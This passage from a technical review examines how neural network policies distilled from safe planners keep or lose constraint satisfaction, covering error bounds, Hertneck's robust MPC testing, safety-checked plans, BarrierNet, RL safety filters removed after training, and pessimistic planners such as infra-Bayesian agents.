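The experiment is limited evidence about planners for two reasons. The teacher was a network that ran no safety check, so what the student lost was learned obstacle avoidance. Twelve terms may also be too few to reproduce the teacher, which would make this another case of the mismatch that Song and colleagues suspected of causing compounding errors. A larger student might have copied the teacher well enough to avoid the obstacle.

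Another result helps distinguish these explanations. Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa also trained a formula with the same twelve terms on simulated runs, with the obstacle penalty in the cost function. It entered the obstacle in only one of 500 runs, and only slightly. Twelve terms were therefore enough to avoid the obstacle in nearly every run, and imitation was a poor way to find the right coefficients. However, the researchers had selected the terms for this second formula, which gave it an advantage over the imitator.

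The experiment included two other tasks, controlling the levels in a pair of water tanks and damping an oscillator. The distilled students broke no constraints in either, though they followed their targets less accurately. The systems probably seldom came close enough to their constraints for these errors to cause a violation.

### How small errors grow when actions are continuous

The favourable result by Foster and colleagues depends on the chance that the student matches its teacher's every action throughout a run. A student that plays Go can match its teacher's moves exactly. But a student that outputs a steering angle almost always differs slightly from its teacher, so the chance of matching throughout a run is close to zero and the argument gives no useful bound. It then matters whether small deviations shrink or grow.

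*SD-DPC* contains a bound that shows the difference. Suppose the student's action is always within ε of the teacher's, and a change of 1 in the action moves the next state by at most L. Let a be the largest factor by which one step can magnify an existing deviation. After t steps, the student's state differs from the teacher's by at most

L · ε · (1 + a + a² + … + aᵗ⁻¹)

With L = 1, ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the error bound is 0.01 if a is 0.9, 0.1 if a is 1, and about 138 if a is 1.1. Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa note that a is usually above 1 because it combines worst cases that may never occur together. The bound is therefore often far too pessimistic over long runs, and it doesn't show that errors grow this fast.

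Theoretical work from 2025 shows that they sometimes do, even in systems that correct small deviations by themselves.

For example, suppose a car's sideways distance from the centre of its lane changes from x to 0.5x + u in each step, where u is the steering correction. With u = 0, the car drifts back to the centre. The teacher drives exactly along the centre, so every record shows x = 0 and u = 0. A student that has learned u = 0 and one that has learned u = 0.6x both fit these records perfectly. But under the second student's control, x becomes 1.1x at each step, so a deviation of 1 millimetre grows to almost 14 metres in 100 steps.

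*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* examines two remedies for this gap. Exploratory data collection disturbs the teacher during its demonstrations, so the data include its recoveries. Action chunking has the student commit to several actions at a time, which lets a self-correcting system damp a deviation before the student responds to it again. DAgger also collects the missing data. None of these methods guarantees that the student will obey a constraint.

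### A teacher that leaves room for errors

A guarantee is possible if the planner is designed to tolerate small errors in its control inputs. Hertneck and colleagues built such a planner for their reactor, then tested whether a network's errors stayed within the tolerated range. Their method has four steps.

1. Choose a tolerance η, the largest input error that the planner must be able to absorb.
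2. Shrink the permitted sets in the planner's problem. The later a step comes in the plan, the more its limits shrink, because errors have had more time to add up.
3. Train a network to imitate this more cautious planner.
4. Simulate runs under the network's control from random starting states. In every state the network reaches, run the planner too and check that the two inputs differ by no more than η.

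If a run passes the test, the network behaved throughout like the planner with a disturbance of at most η. The planner's design tolerates any such disturbance, so the network also satisfied the original constraints. The test compares the network with the planner in the states that the student reaches, which is where the *SD-DPC* student had its largest errors.

The reactor's tolerance was 0.0051, about a quarter of a percent of the coolant's full range. The paper's formula shrinks the permitted deviations in temperature and concentration by about 27% at the end of the plan. An older method of making the planner robust would have allowed an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, which no network could achieve.

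The network trained on 1.6 million of the planner's solutions, and 99.87% of 34,980 test runs passed. Hertneck and colleagues concluded with 99% confidence that the network keeps the reactor stable and within its constraints from at least 99% of starting states. A run failed the test if the network exceeded the tolerance at any point, even if the run broke no constraint, so the true figure may be higher. The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a four-core computer.

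The method assumes that the model f is exact apart from the input error, and that some controller can bring two nearby trajectories together. Without such a controller, no amount of shrinking would contain the errors. The tolerance η also has to be achievable. A network with a continuous output can't stay within a small η on both sides of a point where the planner switches abruptly between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right.

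### What a sampling bound establishes

The number of test runs follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed average is likely to be from the true one. Let p be the true failure rate and q the share of failures in n independent runs. In its one-sided form, the inequality says that

the chance of observing a q for which p ≥ q + g is at most exp(−2ng²)

To bound the failure rate to within one percentage point at 99% confidence, set g = 0.01 and require the right-hand side to be 0.01. This gives

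n = ln(100) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 23,026

Hertneck and colleagues used the two-sided form, which also limits errors in the harmless direction and raises the required number of runs to about 26,500. They needed still more because 0.13% of their runs failed, leaving a gap of only 0.87 percentage points below the 1% limit.

Hoeffding's inequality requires far more runs than necessary when failures are rare. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 1% at 459 runs. So 459 runs without a failure are enough to show at 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, whereas Hoeffding's inequality would require 23,026. Showing at the same confidence that fewer than one run in a million fails still takes about 4.6 million runs without a failure, compared with about 2.3 trillion under Hoeffding's inequality.

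The bound applies only to starting states drawn from the distribution used in the test. A network can pass the test even if it always fails in a corner that contains half a percent of those states. An operator who often starts the reactor in that corner would see far more failures than the bound implies. Random simulation missed some of the ACAS Xu collisions in much the same way.

The bound also depends on the simulator's accuracy, so thousands of runs with the wrong coolant temperature are poor evidence about the real plant. The bound counts a brief excursion beyond a limit the same as an explosion. Even a failure rate of 1% per run may be unacceptable, since a plant with 100 starts a day could average one failure a day.

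Repeated testing also makes the true confidence somewhat lower than 99%. Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the number of runs is fixed in advance, but the 2018 procedure adds runs until the network passes or the number of runs reaches a maximum, and retrains the network if it fails. Each extra check gives the network another chance to pass by luck. A developer can fix this by dividing the permitted 1% chance of error among the planned tests, which requires relatively few additional runs.

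### Bounding the error between training points

In *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025) derived a limit on the error that holds in every permitted state, instead of relying on sampling. The limit uses Lipschitz constants, which measure how steeply a function can change. If a controller has a Lipschitz constant of 5, moving the state by 0.1 changes its output by at most 0.5.

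Suppose every permitted state lies within a distance d of some training point, and the network's error at the training points is at most e. Moving from a training point to a nearby state changes the planner's input by at most L₁d and the network's by at most L₂d, where L₁ and L₂ are their Lipschitz constants. The error in any state is therefore at most

e + (L₁ + L₂) · d

A developer can space the training data so that this limit stays below the tolerance of a robust planner like Hertneck's. The guarantee would then cover all permitted states and would not depend on a statistical confidence level.

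The difficulty is the amount of data needed. Alsmeier and colleagues trained two small networks to balance a pendulum. The network trained in the ordinary way had a Lipschitz constant of 384. The other also learned to match the slope of the planner's output at each training point, which lowered the constant to 208 and the largest training error from 3.2 to 1.8.

For the torque to be accurate to 0.1 newton-metres (about 1% of the maximum torque gravity can exert on this pendulum), the better network would need about 54 million evenly spaced training points, even if the planner's own constant and the error at the training points were zero. The experiment used 350. Halving the distance between points multiplies their number by 4 for the pendulum's two-dimensional state and by 1,024 for a ten-dimensional state.

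The experiment doesn't demonstrate the guarantee, because the planner wasn't robust and the training errors alone were far too large. Both networks swung the pendulum up, but they violated constraints during 46.5% and 39.6% of the run. Matching slopes improved the imitation but didn't make it safe. The theory also requires the planner's output to have a finite Lipschitz constant. A planner that switches abruptly between passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right doesn't meet this condition.

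### Checking the network's plan before using it

The network no longer has to meet conditions on its accuracy if the controller keeps the planner's check. In *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023) trained a network to output the planner's whole sequence of N inputs instead of only the first. The controller also stores a plan already known to be safe. At each step, the controller does the following:

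1. It measures the state and asks the network for a new plan.
2. It simulates the plan with the model f and checks every input, every state and the terminal set.
3. If the new plan passes and costs no more than the stored one, the controller adopts it. Otherwise it keeps the stored plan.
4. It applies the first input, removes it from the plan, adds the terminal controller's input at the end, and stores the result.

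The fallback is the rest of the last safe plan. It always exists, for the same reason that ordinary MPC always has a valid plan at the next step. The cost comparison in the third step ensures that the system also makes progress towards its target.

This works because the check simulates only one plan, so it takes much less computation than an optimizer, which simulates many candidates. For a simulated quadcopter with ten state variables, the network took 0.065 milliseconds and the check 0.146. A conventional solver took more than 1.5 seconds, which is too slow for a quadcopter that needs a new input every 0.1 seconds. The check took most of the controller's running time, but the network and check together were still thousands of times faster than the solver.

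Without the check, the network kept the quadcopter within its constraints in 84.8% of runs. In one example, the quadcopter flew safely for about half a second and then hit a wall. With the check, the controller rejected the network's plan in three time steps of the same flight, and the quadcopter avoided the wall. All runs with the check were safe, and the controller used the stored plan in about 8% of time steps.

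In the reactor, the network alone was safe in 99.9% of runs, yet the controller rejected the network's plan and used the stored one in almost half of all steps. Nearly all of these rejections happened because the new plan scored worse on the control objective, and only 0.2% involved a limit on the reactor's state. The frequency of fallback is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a network is.

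The guarantee requires a safe plan at the start, a terminal set with a working controller, and an accurate model. Hose and colleagues leave the handling of model errors to future work. If a gust of wind pushes the quadcopter away from its predicted position, the rest of the stored plan may no longer be safe. A change in the constraints causes a similar problem. If a wall moves, the check can use its new position immediately, but the stored plan was guaranteed to be safe only for the old position, and the network may not offer a better plan in time.

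*PILOT* (Pulver, Eiras and colleagues, 2020) repairs the network's plan instead of rejecting it. The original planner, for simulated city driving, has two stages. A slow first stage finds a rough plan, and an optimizer refines it under limits on speed, steering, road position and distance from other vehicles. *PILOT* replaces the slow stage with a network and keeps the optimizer. This cut the average planning time from 0.87 to 0.12 seconds, with almost no loss in plan quality. Without the optimizer, the network met the constraints less often, and it often proposed movements that a car can't physically make.

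The repaired plan satisfies the constraints only if the optimizer converges. The optimizer converged in 96.8% of problems when it started from the network's rough plan, compared with 99.2% for the original first stage. On a simpler set of problems with at most three stationary vehicles, it converged in 99.4%. A car would need a fallback for when the optimizer fails to converge, such as the stored plan that Hose and colleagues use.

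### Building the constraint into the network

Designers can also make the check the last layer of the network, so that training takes it into account. Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *BarrierNet*, did this with control barrier functions. Such a function, b, is positive while the system is safe and reaches zero at the edge of the safe region. The layer permits only inputs for which

(rate of change of b) + p · b ≥ 0

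where p is a positive number. The closer the system gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach, so b never falls below zero.

One of their examples is a car that must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. Here b is the gap minus 1.8 times the car's speed. Suppose the gap is 40 metres, the car is driving at 20 metres per second, and the one in front at 18. Then b is 4 metres. If p is 0.5, the condition allows the car to hold its speed or slow down, but not to speed up. If p is 0.1, the car has to brake at 0.89 metres per second squared or more.

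The earlier layers of the network propose an input and choose p. The last layer then solves a small optimization problem to find the permitted input closest to the proposal. Training can adjust p to imitate the teacher more closely, but every positive p keeps b from crossing zero. The car therefore keeps its distance whatever weights the network learns, though the weights affect how early it brakes.

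Xiao and colleagues also tested a change in the constraint. They trained networks to steer a robot around an obstacle with a 6-metre radius, then enlarged the obstacle. An ordinary network took the same path as before and hit it. The network with the barrier layer went around it, because the radius is a number in b that the designers can change without retraining.

The guarantee depends on an exact model in which the input has a linear effect on the state's rate of change. It also assumes that a permitted input exists, which may not be true if the brakes are too weak. The designers have to fix the number of constraints before training, which is awkward on a road where the number of nearby vehicles changes. The layer also acts only at intervals, so when the teacher drove exactly at the 1.8-second limit, the student sometimes dipped slightly below it between decisions. This did not happen when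 the teacher kept a little more distance.

Distillation can add a safety check that the teacher lacked. In *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control*, Hartmann and Naghizadeh (2026) started with two driving networks that had learned by trial and error in a simulator. They replaced each network's output layer with a small MPC planner that looks one second ahead. The earlier layers supply the planner's targets and costs, and explicit constraints keep the car between the road edges and away from the four nearest vehicles. They then used DAgger to train these modified networks to imitate the originals.

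The table shows failure rates, defined as the collision rate plus the rate of leaving the road. CARLA is a driving simulator, and nuPlan and Waymo are collections of recorded traffic scenes. Neither the teachers nor the students were trained on the Waymo scenes.

| Driver | CARLA | nuPlan | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 0.245 | 0.181 | 0.298 |
| Ordinary student | 0.226 | 0.205 | 0.299 |
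| Student with MPC layer, no road or vehicle constraints | 0.224 | 0.220 | 0.280 |
| Student with MPC layer and constraints | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.261 |
| Large teacher | 0.052 | 0.039 | 0.059 |
| Ordinary student | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Student with MPC layer, no road or vehicle constraints | 0.052 | 0.044 | 0.059 |
| Student with MPC layer and constraints | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.046 |

The MPC layer made little difference without the constraints, so the improvement seems to come from the constraints. They helped the weak teacher's student most on CARLA and the strong teacher's student most on the unfamiliar Waymo scenes. Hartmann and Naghizadeh suggest that explicit constraints carry over to new places better than learned behaviour does. This advantage may be smaller on a real road, because the simulated cars received exact map data and a real car has to detect the road edges.

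These constraints are soft. With strict ones, the planner would have no solution in the last moments before an unavoidable crash, and the network would have no output. Soft constraints let the planner choose the least bad action, but they don't guarantee that its plan will satisfy them. The planner also assumes that other vehicles continue at constant speed in their current direction, and its safety zones fit crossing traffic only approximately. A car can therefore satisfy every constraint in its plan and still collide with a vehicle that turns.

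## Policies trained behind a safety filter that is then removed

Hose and colleagues trained their quadcopter's network without a safety check and checked its plans only in flight. In reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error to collect more reward, developers often run a check during training too, so that the network can experiment without crashing. This check is called a safety filter or a shield. If the network learned to choose safe actions by itself, developers could remove the filter after training and save computation. Several experiments have tested whether networks learn this by switching the filter off.

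### Two places for a filter

A filter assigns a set of allowed actions to every state. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define this set through the risk of each action, which is the probability of eventually breaking the safety rule if the safest available actions follow:

risk(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) · (lowest achievable probability of a violation from s′)

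allowed(s) = all actions a with risk(s,a) ≤ δ

The designer chooses the threshold δ. In the planner's formula from the first section, c(s,a,M) would be the risk minus δ. If no action passes, the filter allows the least risky actions.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put the filter. A preemptive filter removes forbidden actions before the learner chooses, while a post-posed filter replaces the learner's choice if it is forbidden.

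One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and must stay open for at least three seconds. If no water is flowing out, opening the valve can add up to 6 litres before it can close. The filter therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

### Why the learner may get no warning

Suppose the tank contains 95 litres. A preemptive filter prevents the learner from ever opening the valve at this level, so no experience corrects its network's score for opening it. That score is based on what the network learned at lower levels, where opening the valve was allowed and may have been a good choice.

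With a post-posed filter, the learner can try to open the valve, but it experiences the result of a different action. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, treat the filter as part of the environment. If φ(s,a) is the action that the filter lets through, the learner receives the reward

r_φ(s,a) = r(s, φ(s,a))

and the next state also depends on φ(s,a). If the filter keeps the valve closed, then "open" and "keep closed" have exactly the same value at 95 litres. Even a perfectly trained learner has no reason to prefer one over the other, and without the filter it might choose either. A student that imitates a planner is better off in this respect, because its labels at least favour the permitted action.

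### Switching the filter off in Snake

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* with a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A snake wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off its opponent. Whenever the learner's snake approached a crossing, the filter calculated the probability of a collision within the next few steps for each corridor and blocked the corridors that were too risky.

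Four agents trained for 270,000 steps each. One had no filter, and one had a filter that blocked moves with a collision risk above 1%. The other two had filters that also deducted 100 points for every blocked move, the same penalty as for losing a game. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a filter and 1,000 with the 1% filter.

| Training | Wins without filter | Wins with filter |
|---|---|---|
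| No filter | 870 | 913 |
| Filter at 1% risk, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Filter at 1% risk, with penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Filter at 50% risk, with penalty | 741 | 925 |

With the filter on, the agents did about equally well and never lost through a collision. With it off, the agent trained without a filter won 43 fewer games, and the agent trained behind the filter without penalties won 208 fewer. The two agents trained behind the filter with penalties won 143 and 184 fewer.

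Wins measure safety only indirectly, but Könighofer and colleagues also counted collisions every 10,000 training steps, with the filter off. The agent trained without a filter learned to avoid collisions best. A more cautious type of agent showed the same pattern, although penalties from the strict filter clearly reduced its collisions. Each row of the table appears to describe a single training run, so chance may explain some of the differences.

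Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties worked poorly because they applied to moves that might lead to a collision later, instead of to the collision itself. The size of the penalty may also have been a problem, since under the strict filter a move with a 2% risk received the same penalty as one that was certain to end in a crash. The filter also kept the learner out of the positions that follow a bad move, so it got no practice at escaping from them. Ross and colleagues' Super Mario student got stuck against obstacles for a similar reason.

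### Removing the filter gradually

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) switched safety filters off partway through training. They used six grid worlds in which the agent has incomplete information, for example because it sees only nearby squares. The filter tracked every state consistent with the agent's observations and allowed only actions that were safe in all of them.

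Training lasted 5,000 episodes. In two of the four versions, the filter was fully active for the first 1,000. The researchers then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table gives average violations over 5,000 episodes, counting at most one per episode.

| Filter | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
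| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

Removing the filter gradually gives the agent the experience it was missing. Occasionally a forbidden action goes through and the agent receives the negative reward. The filter still prevents most accidents, which partly explains why there were few during learning. The method requires some real violations, which are acceptable in a simulator but may not be elsewhere.

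In Carr and colleagues' experiments, even agents whose filter was suddenly removed had only half as many violations as agents that never used one, whereas in Snake the agent trained without a filter did best. One likely reason is that Carr and colleagues' agents kept learning after the filter was gone and could correct some of their bad habits, while the Snake agents had no further training.

The grid worlds were also very hard to learn without a filter. In one maze, an agent moving at random hit a trap after about 12 steps, while a filtered one reached the exit after about 47. In another task, the unfiltered agent learned to hide in a corner and never tried to reach its goal. Pranger and Könighofer also found that an agent trained without a filter never learned to evade a patrolling opponent, while a filtered one soon reached its goal reliably. A filter that helps an agent learn the task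 can therefore improve its later safety, even if the agent comes to depend on the filter.

### A robot that kept its safe behaviour

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a policy can absorb a constraint. In simulation, a filter corrects the policy's proposed movements with a control barrier function, as the last layer of *BarrierNet* does. The reward includes a safety term that depends on the original proposal, so the policy gets a lower reward for an unsafe proposal even though the filter prevented any harm.

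Yang and colleagues then ran the policy without the filter on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. The robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs, even under commands that would have caused policies trained without the method to fail. They wanted to remove the filter because humanoid robots have little computing power to spare and their sensors give noisy position estimates.

The training signals differed from those in Snake, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. A barrier function changes smoothly with the distance to an obstacle, so a reward based on it can penalize very bad proposals more than slightly bad ones, whereas the penalty in Snake was fixed. Yang and colleagues also varied the simulated physics during training, which exposed the policy to a wider range of situations.

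The paper's safety proof shows that a filter designed for continuous time still works, with a small error, in a simulator that advances in short steps. The proof doesn't cover the robot's policy acting without the filter. The evidence for that case comes from the tests, which can't rule out failures in other situations.

### Scoring a blocked action

Alshiekh and colleagues considered two ways to update a learner after a post-posed filter replaces its action. The learner can assign a penalty to the blocked action, which discourages unsafe proposals but doesn't guarantee that they disappear from the final policy. Or it can assign the replacement's reward to the blocked action, which makes unsafe proposals look as good as safe ones. Alshiekh and colleagues concluded that the filter has to stay on in both cases.

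A third option, used in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiong and Jagannathan, 2021), is to record only the replacement action and its reward. The learner then gets accurate information about the safe action but none about the blocked one. *RECREG* (2026) instead builds safety into the rule that updates the policy's value estimates, but it also keeps its filter during deployment.

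*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) penalizes the blocked action and separately records the replacement and its reward. The method improves on model predictive shielding, which relies on a backup controller such as full braking. Before each action, model predictive shielding simulates whether the backup could still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If not, the backup takes over at once. This is safe, but braking in front of every obstacle may prevent a robot from ever getting past one.

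The dynamic version replaces the blocked action with one from a short-range planner. The planner looks for the sequence of actions with the highest

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ,aₙ)

Here r₀ to rₙ₋₁ are the rewards of the planned steps, γ is a discount on later rewards, and Q is the learner's estimate of the return after those steps. The experiments used n = 5. The backup must still work from every planned state. If the planner finds no sequence that meets this condition, the backup acts.

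On eight tasks with moving obstacles, the older filter intervened about 90 times per episode and the dynamic one about 21 times. (These are averages of the per-task results in the paper's table. The paper's text gives 124.1 and 24.7, which don't match the table.) Interventions fell during training with the dynamic filter but sometimes increased with the older one, as the learner explored less and headed straight for the goal and into the obstacles.

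The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule, because the planner also supplied better replacements. The learner still depended on the filter in some tasks. In the hardest case, the dynamic filter intervened about 105 times per episode.

### Reasons to leave the filter on

Oh and colleagues proved that if a filter blocks only actions that would make a later failure possible, the best policy trained and run behind it earns as much reward as the best safe policy. In their experiments, filtered learners committed no violations during training and matched or outperformed unfiltered ones. The theorem covers only policies that run behind the same filter, and such a policy can be optimal even if it constantly proposes unsafe actions, which the filter blocks.

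*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a paper on training robots for competitive games, also calls for using the same filter in training and deployment. The policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary interventions by the filter. The filter runs before every action, but it relies on a trained network to estimate which actions are safe, and those estimates can be wrong in unfamiliar states.

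A filter also takes time to run. In Snake, calculating risks up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps. Banerjee and colleagues' planner, which needs a perfect, deterministic model of the environment, took 0.4 seconds whenever the filter intervened, although they had not optimized their program. Filters can slow training too, since developers often run thousands of simulations in parallel. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) reduced the computing time by replacing a general-purpose solver with a direct formula.

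A safety filter can also make an agent too cautious. In Snake, the strict filter sometimes kept the agent away from apples that carried only a slight risk, which gave the opponent time to win. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a filter that intervenes only at the last moment can make a robot oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck there. Their agent simulates several steps ahead with the filter included, so it can choose a better route before reaching the edge.

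Training with penalties and no filter can also make a policy too cautious. Banerjee and colleagues tested three methods of this general kind on the tasks with moving obstacles. The policies learned to stay away from both the obstacles and the goal, and most still had some collisions.

### Distilling a fallback that can be verified

A safety filter needs a safe fallback action, and engineers want to prove that the fallback works. Since large networks are hard to verify, some researchers distil the trained network into linear controllers, which multiply each measurement by a fixed number and add the results. They then try to verify these controllers and use them as the fallback.

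Xiong and Jagannathan found that distilling a network into a controller that can be proved safe can fail when the network is trained for goals besides safety. They trained one network to keep a pendulum within 90 degrees of upright, and another to do this while also keeping the pendulum moving. They then distilled 50 linear controllers from each network. A verification program proved that 35 of the controllers from the first network were safe, but none from the second.

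A controller that fails verification isn't necessarily unsafe, since the program may be unable to find a proof. The result also comes from a single, simple system. But it is plausible because the two goals conflict. A linear controller that keeps a pendulum near upright normally brings it to rest, while the second network earned extra reward for movement.

Xiong and Jagannathan designed the fallback controllers separately, using a classical method that accounts only for stability, and verified them before training the network. They then trained the network behind a filter that used these controllers, and kept the filter in place afterwards. The network had no violations during training on any of the 23 tasks they report, and on 19 of them it earned more reward than a network trained without the filter.

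## Planners that assume the worst, copied into a policy

Banerjee and colleagues' safety filter needs an exact model of its environment, which is rarely available for real systems. A pessimistic planner instead judges each choice by its worst outcome across several models it can't rule out. A policy distilled from this planner can copy caution that shows up in the planner's ordinary actions, but some kinds of caution don't.

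### The maximin rule

Pessimistic planners often use the maximin rule:

choose the policy π with the highest value of min V(π, M), where the minimum runs over all models M in the set

V(π, M) is the expected total reward of following π if M is correct. The rule assigns no probabilities to the models, so a far-fetched model in the set counts as much as a plausible one.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of rational agents introduced in 2020 by Vanessa Kosoy and a pseudonymous co-author, Diffractor, builds on this rule. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis about its environment a probability, and its strongest guarantees assume that one of the hypotheses is exactly right. That is unrealistic in the real world, because the environment includes the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of environments, so it can describe part of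 the world correctly and leave the rest open. For example, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses in which one recommended action in each state has a guaranteed minimum return and anything can happen after the other actions. The agent can still average over hypotheses using probabilities, but within each hypothesis it assumes the worst environment.

Most work on the theory is mathematical. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) derives upper and lower bounds on how much reward such an agent loses while it learns. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a working agent for very small problems. In one of them, the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms that give a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 arm also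 has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent treated safe and risky worlds as one set, without assigning probabilities to them.

When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent suffered a catastrophe in 4% of runs. A Bayesian agent that put the chance of a risky world at 1% suffered one in 65% of runs, but a Bayesian agent that used the correct 99% did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median loss relative to the best possible policy was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a well-informed Bayesian agent. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to an agent's loss on average, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled that arm 99 times and the Bayesian agent once.

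### A coin flip that the copy drops

The best maximin policy sometimes has to randomize. Suppose action 1 pays 1 under model A and 0 under model B, and action 2 pays 0 under A and 1 under B. Either action alone guarantees 0. If the planner takes action 1 with probability p, its expected payoff is p under A and 1 − p under B. The smaller of the two is highest at p = 0.5, so an even mixture guarantees an expected payoff of 0.5. (This assumes that the environment can't respond to the result of the coin flip.)

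A student trained on many of the planner's choices will learn probabilities close to one half, perhaps 0.51 and 0.49. If it samples its actions from these probabilities, it guarantees 0.49 and loses almost nothing. But many programs always take the network's most likely action, in which case this student would take action 1 every time and guarantee 0.

An agreement score can't detect the problem. The teacher chooses between two actions at random with equal probability, so every student agrees with it half the time on average, whether or not the student randomizes. The favourable result by Foster and colleagues on compounding errors doesn't apply here, because it requires a deterministic teacher.

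Less drastic changes to the sampling also reduce the guarantee. If action 2's payoff under B is 2 instead of 1, the best mixture takes action 1 two-thirds of the time and guarantees 2/3. Developers often sharpen a network's output by lowering its sampling temperature. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so 2/3 and 1/3 become 0.8 and 0.2. The payoff under B then falls from 2/3 to 0.4.

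In infra-Bayesianism, the right mixture can also depend on things that didn't happen. Aryal and colleagues' agent evaluates a plan under each environment as

λ · (expected return) + b

λ is a weight, and the offset b stores the value the plan would have had in branches that observation has since ruled out. The offset keeps later choices consistent with the plan that looked best at the start. In the original example, suppose λ is 1 and the ruled-out branches were worth 1 under A and 0 under B. The two totals are p + 1 and 1 − p, so the planner should take action 2 with certainty. A student that receives only the current state can't distinguish this case from the one where an even mixture is best.

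### When a new model enters the set

A pessimistic planner can also change its choice even when the current state has not changed. Suppose the van from the first section has to catch a ferry. The table gives its chance of arriving in time under three models.

| Model | Route 1 | Route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Roadworks | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Raised drawbridge | 0.1 | 0.5 |

At first the set contains only the first two models. The worst case is 0.8 for route 1 and 0.6 for route 2, so the planner takes route 1, and the student learns to do the same. Then the operator finds out that the drawbridge on route 1 may be up and adds the third model. The worst case is now 0.1 for route 1 and 0.5 for route 2, so the planner switches to route 2. The student receives the same position, time and traffic as before, so it still takes route 1.

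As with the roof rack in the first section, the developers would have to retrain the student, unless it already had an input for the change and had learned to use it. If the operator instead rules out the model that made the planner very cautious, the student still stays cautious.

### Training data from the teacher's safety margin

A policy copies a planner's pessimism better when the set of disturbances stays the same and caution affects nearly all of the planner's actions. Both conditions often hold in robust model predictive control, which plans for all the disturbances that might occur instead of for a single forecast.

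In *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC*, Tagliabue and How (2023) used the planner's safety margin to produce training data for a small drone. Their method has five steps.

1. The engineers set a limit on the disturbances, in this case an outside force of up to 35% of the drone's weight.
2. They estimate the tube, a region around the planned path in which a simple feedback controller can hold the drone despite any disturbance within the limit.
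3. The planner shrinks its constraints, as Hertneck and colleagues' planner did, here by the width of the tube, and flies one demonstration.
4. At every time step of the demonstration, a program picks extra states on the boundary of a box around the tube. It labels each one with the planned input plus K times the distance from the planned state, where K is the feedback controller's fixed matrix.
5. The student trains on the demonstration and the extra states together.

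The fourth step is only a multiplication, so the planner doesn't have to solve a new problem for each label. With eight state quantities and one extra state on each face of the box, a seven-second flight of 70 steps yields 1,120 additional examples.

Tagliabue and How then tested students in simulated wind with a force of 25–30% of the drone's weight. All demonstrations came from calm air, except those for the third row of the table. They counted a flight as a success if the drone never violated a state constraint.

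| Training data | Success with plain imitation | Success with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0% | 97.6% |
| Extra states from a region 5% the size of the tube | 53.5% | 83.3% |
| Demonstrations with random disturbances | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| Extra states from the whole tube | 99.9% | 100% |

The second and fourth rows use the same planner, the same feedback rule and the same number of extra states per step, so the difference comes from where those states lie. Wind pushes the drone to the outer parts of the tube, and the students in the second row had no examples from there. Random disturbances worked nearly as well as the tube, but took 15 to 20 demonstrations to first reach full success, while the tube method needed one.

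The student also copied the planner's caution in real flights. With a hanging load and wind from leaf blowers, an ordinary planner broke a position limit, while the robust planner and its student did not. The caution made the robust planner less accurate on a circular course close to the limits, where its average horizontal error in still air was 27 centimetres, compared with 15 for the ordinary planner. The student ran 280 times as fast as the robust planner on the drone's own computer.

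For a full flip, a more difficult manoeuvre, the researchers trained the student on two demonstrations. They used the tube data for the first, then discarded it and fine-tuned the student on the second. The real drone completed all its flips, including some with an added load. In simulation, seven of the eight versions tested this way still succeeded in wind 100% of the time after fine-tuning. The other fell from 100% to 97%, which may mean that further training on ordinary flights can make the student less robust.

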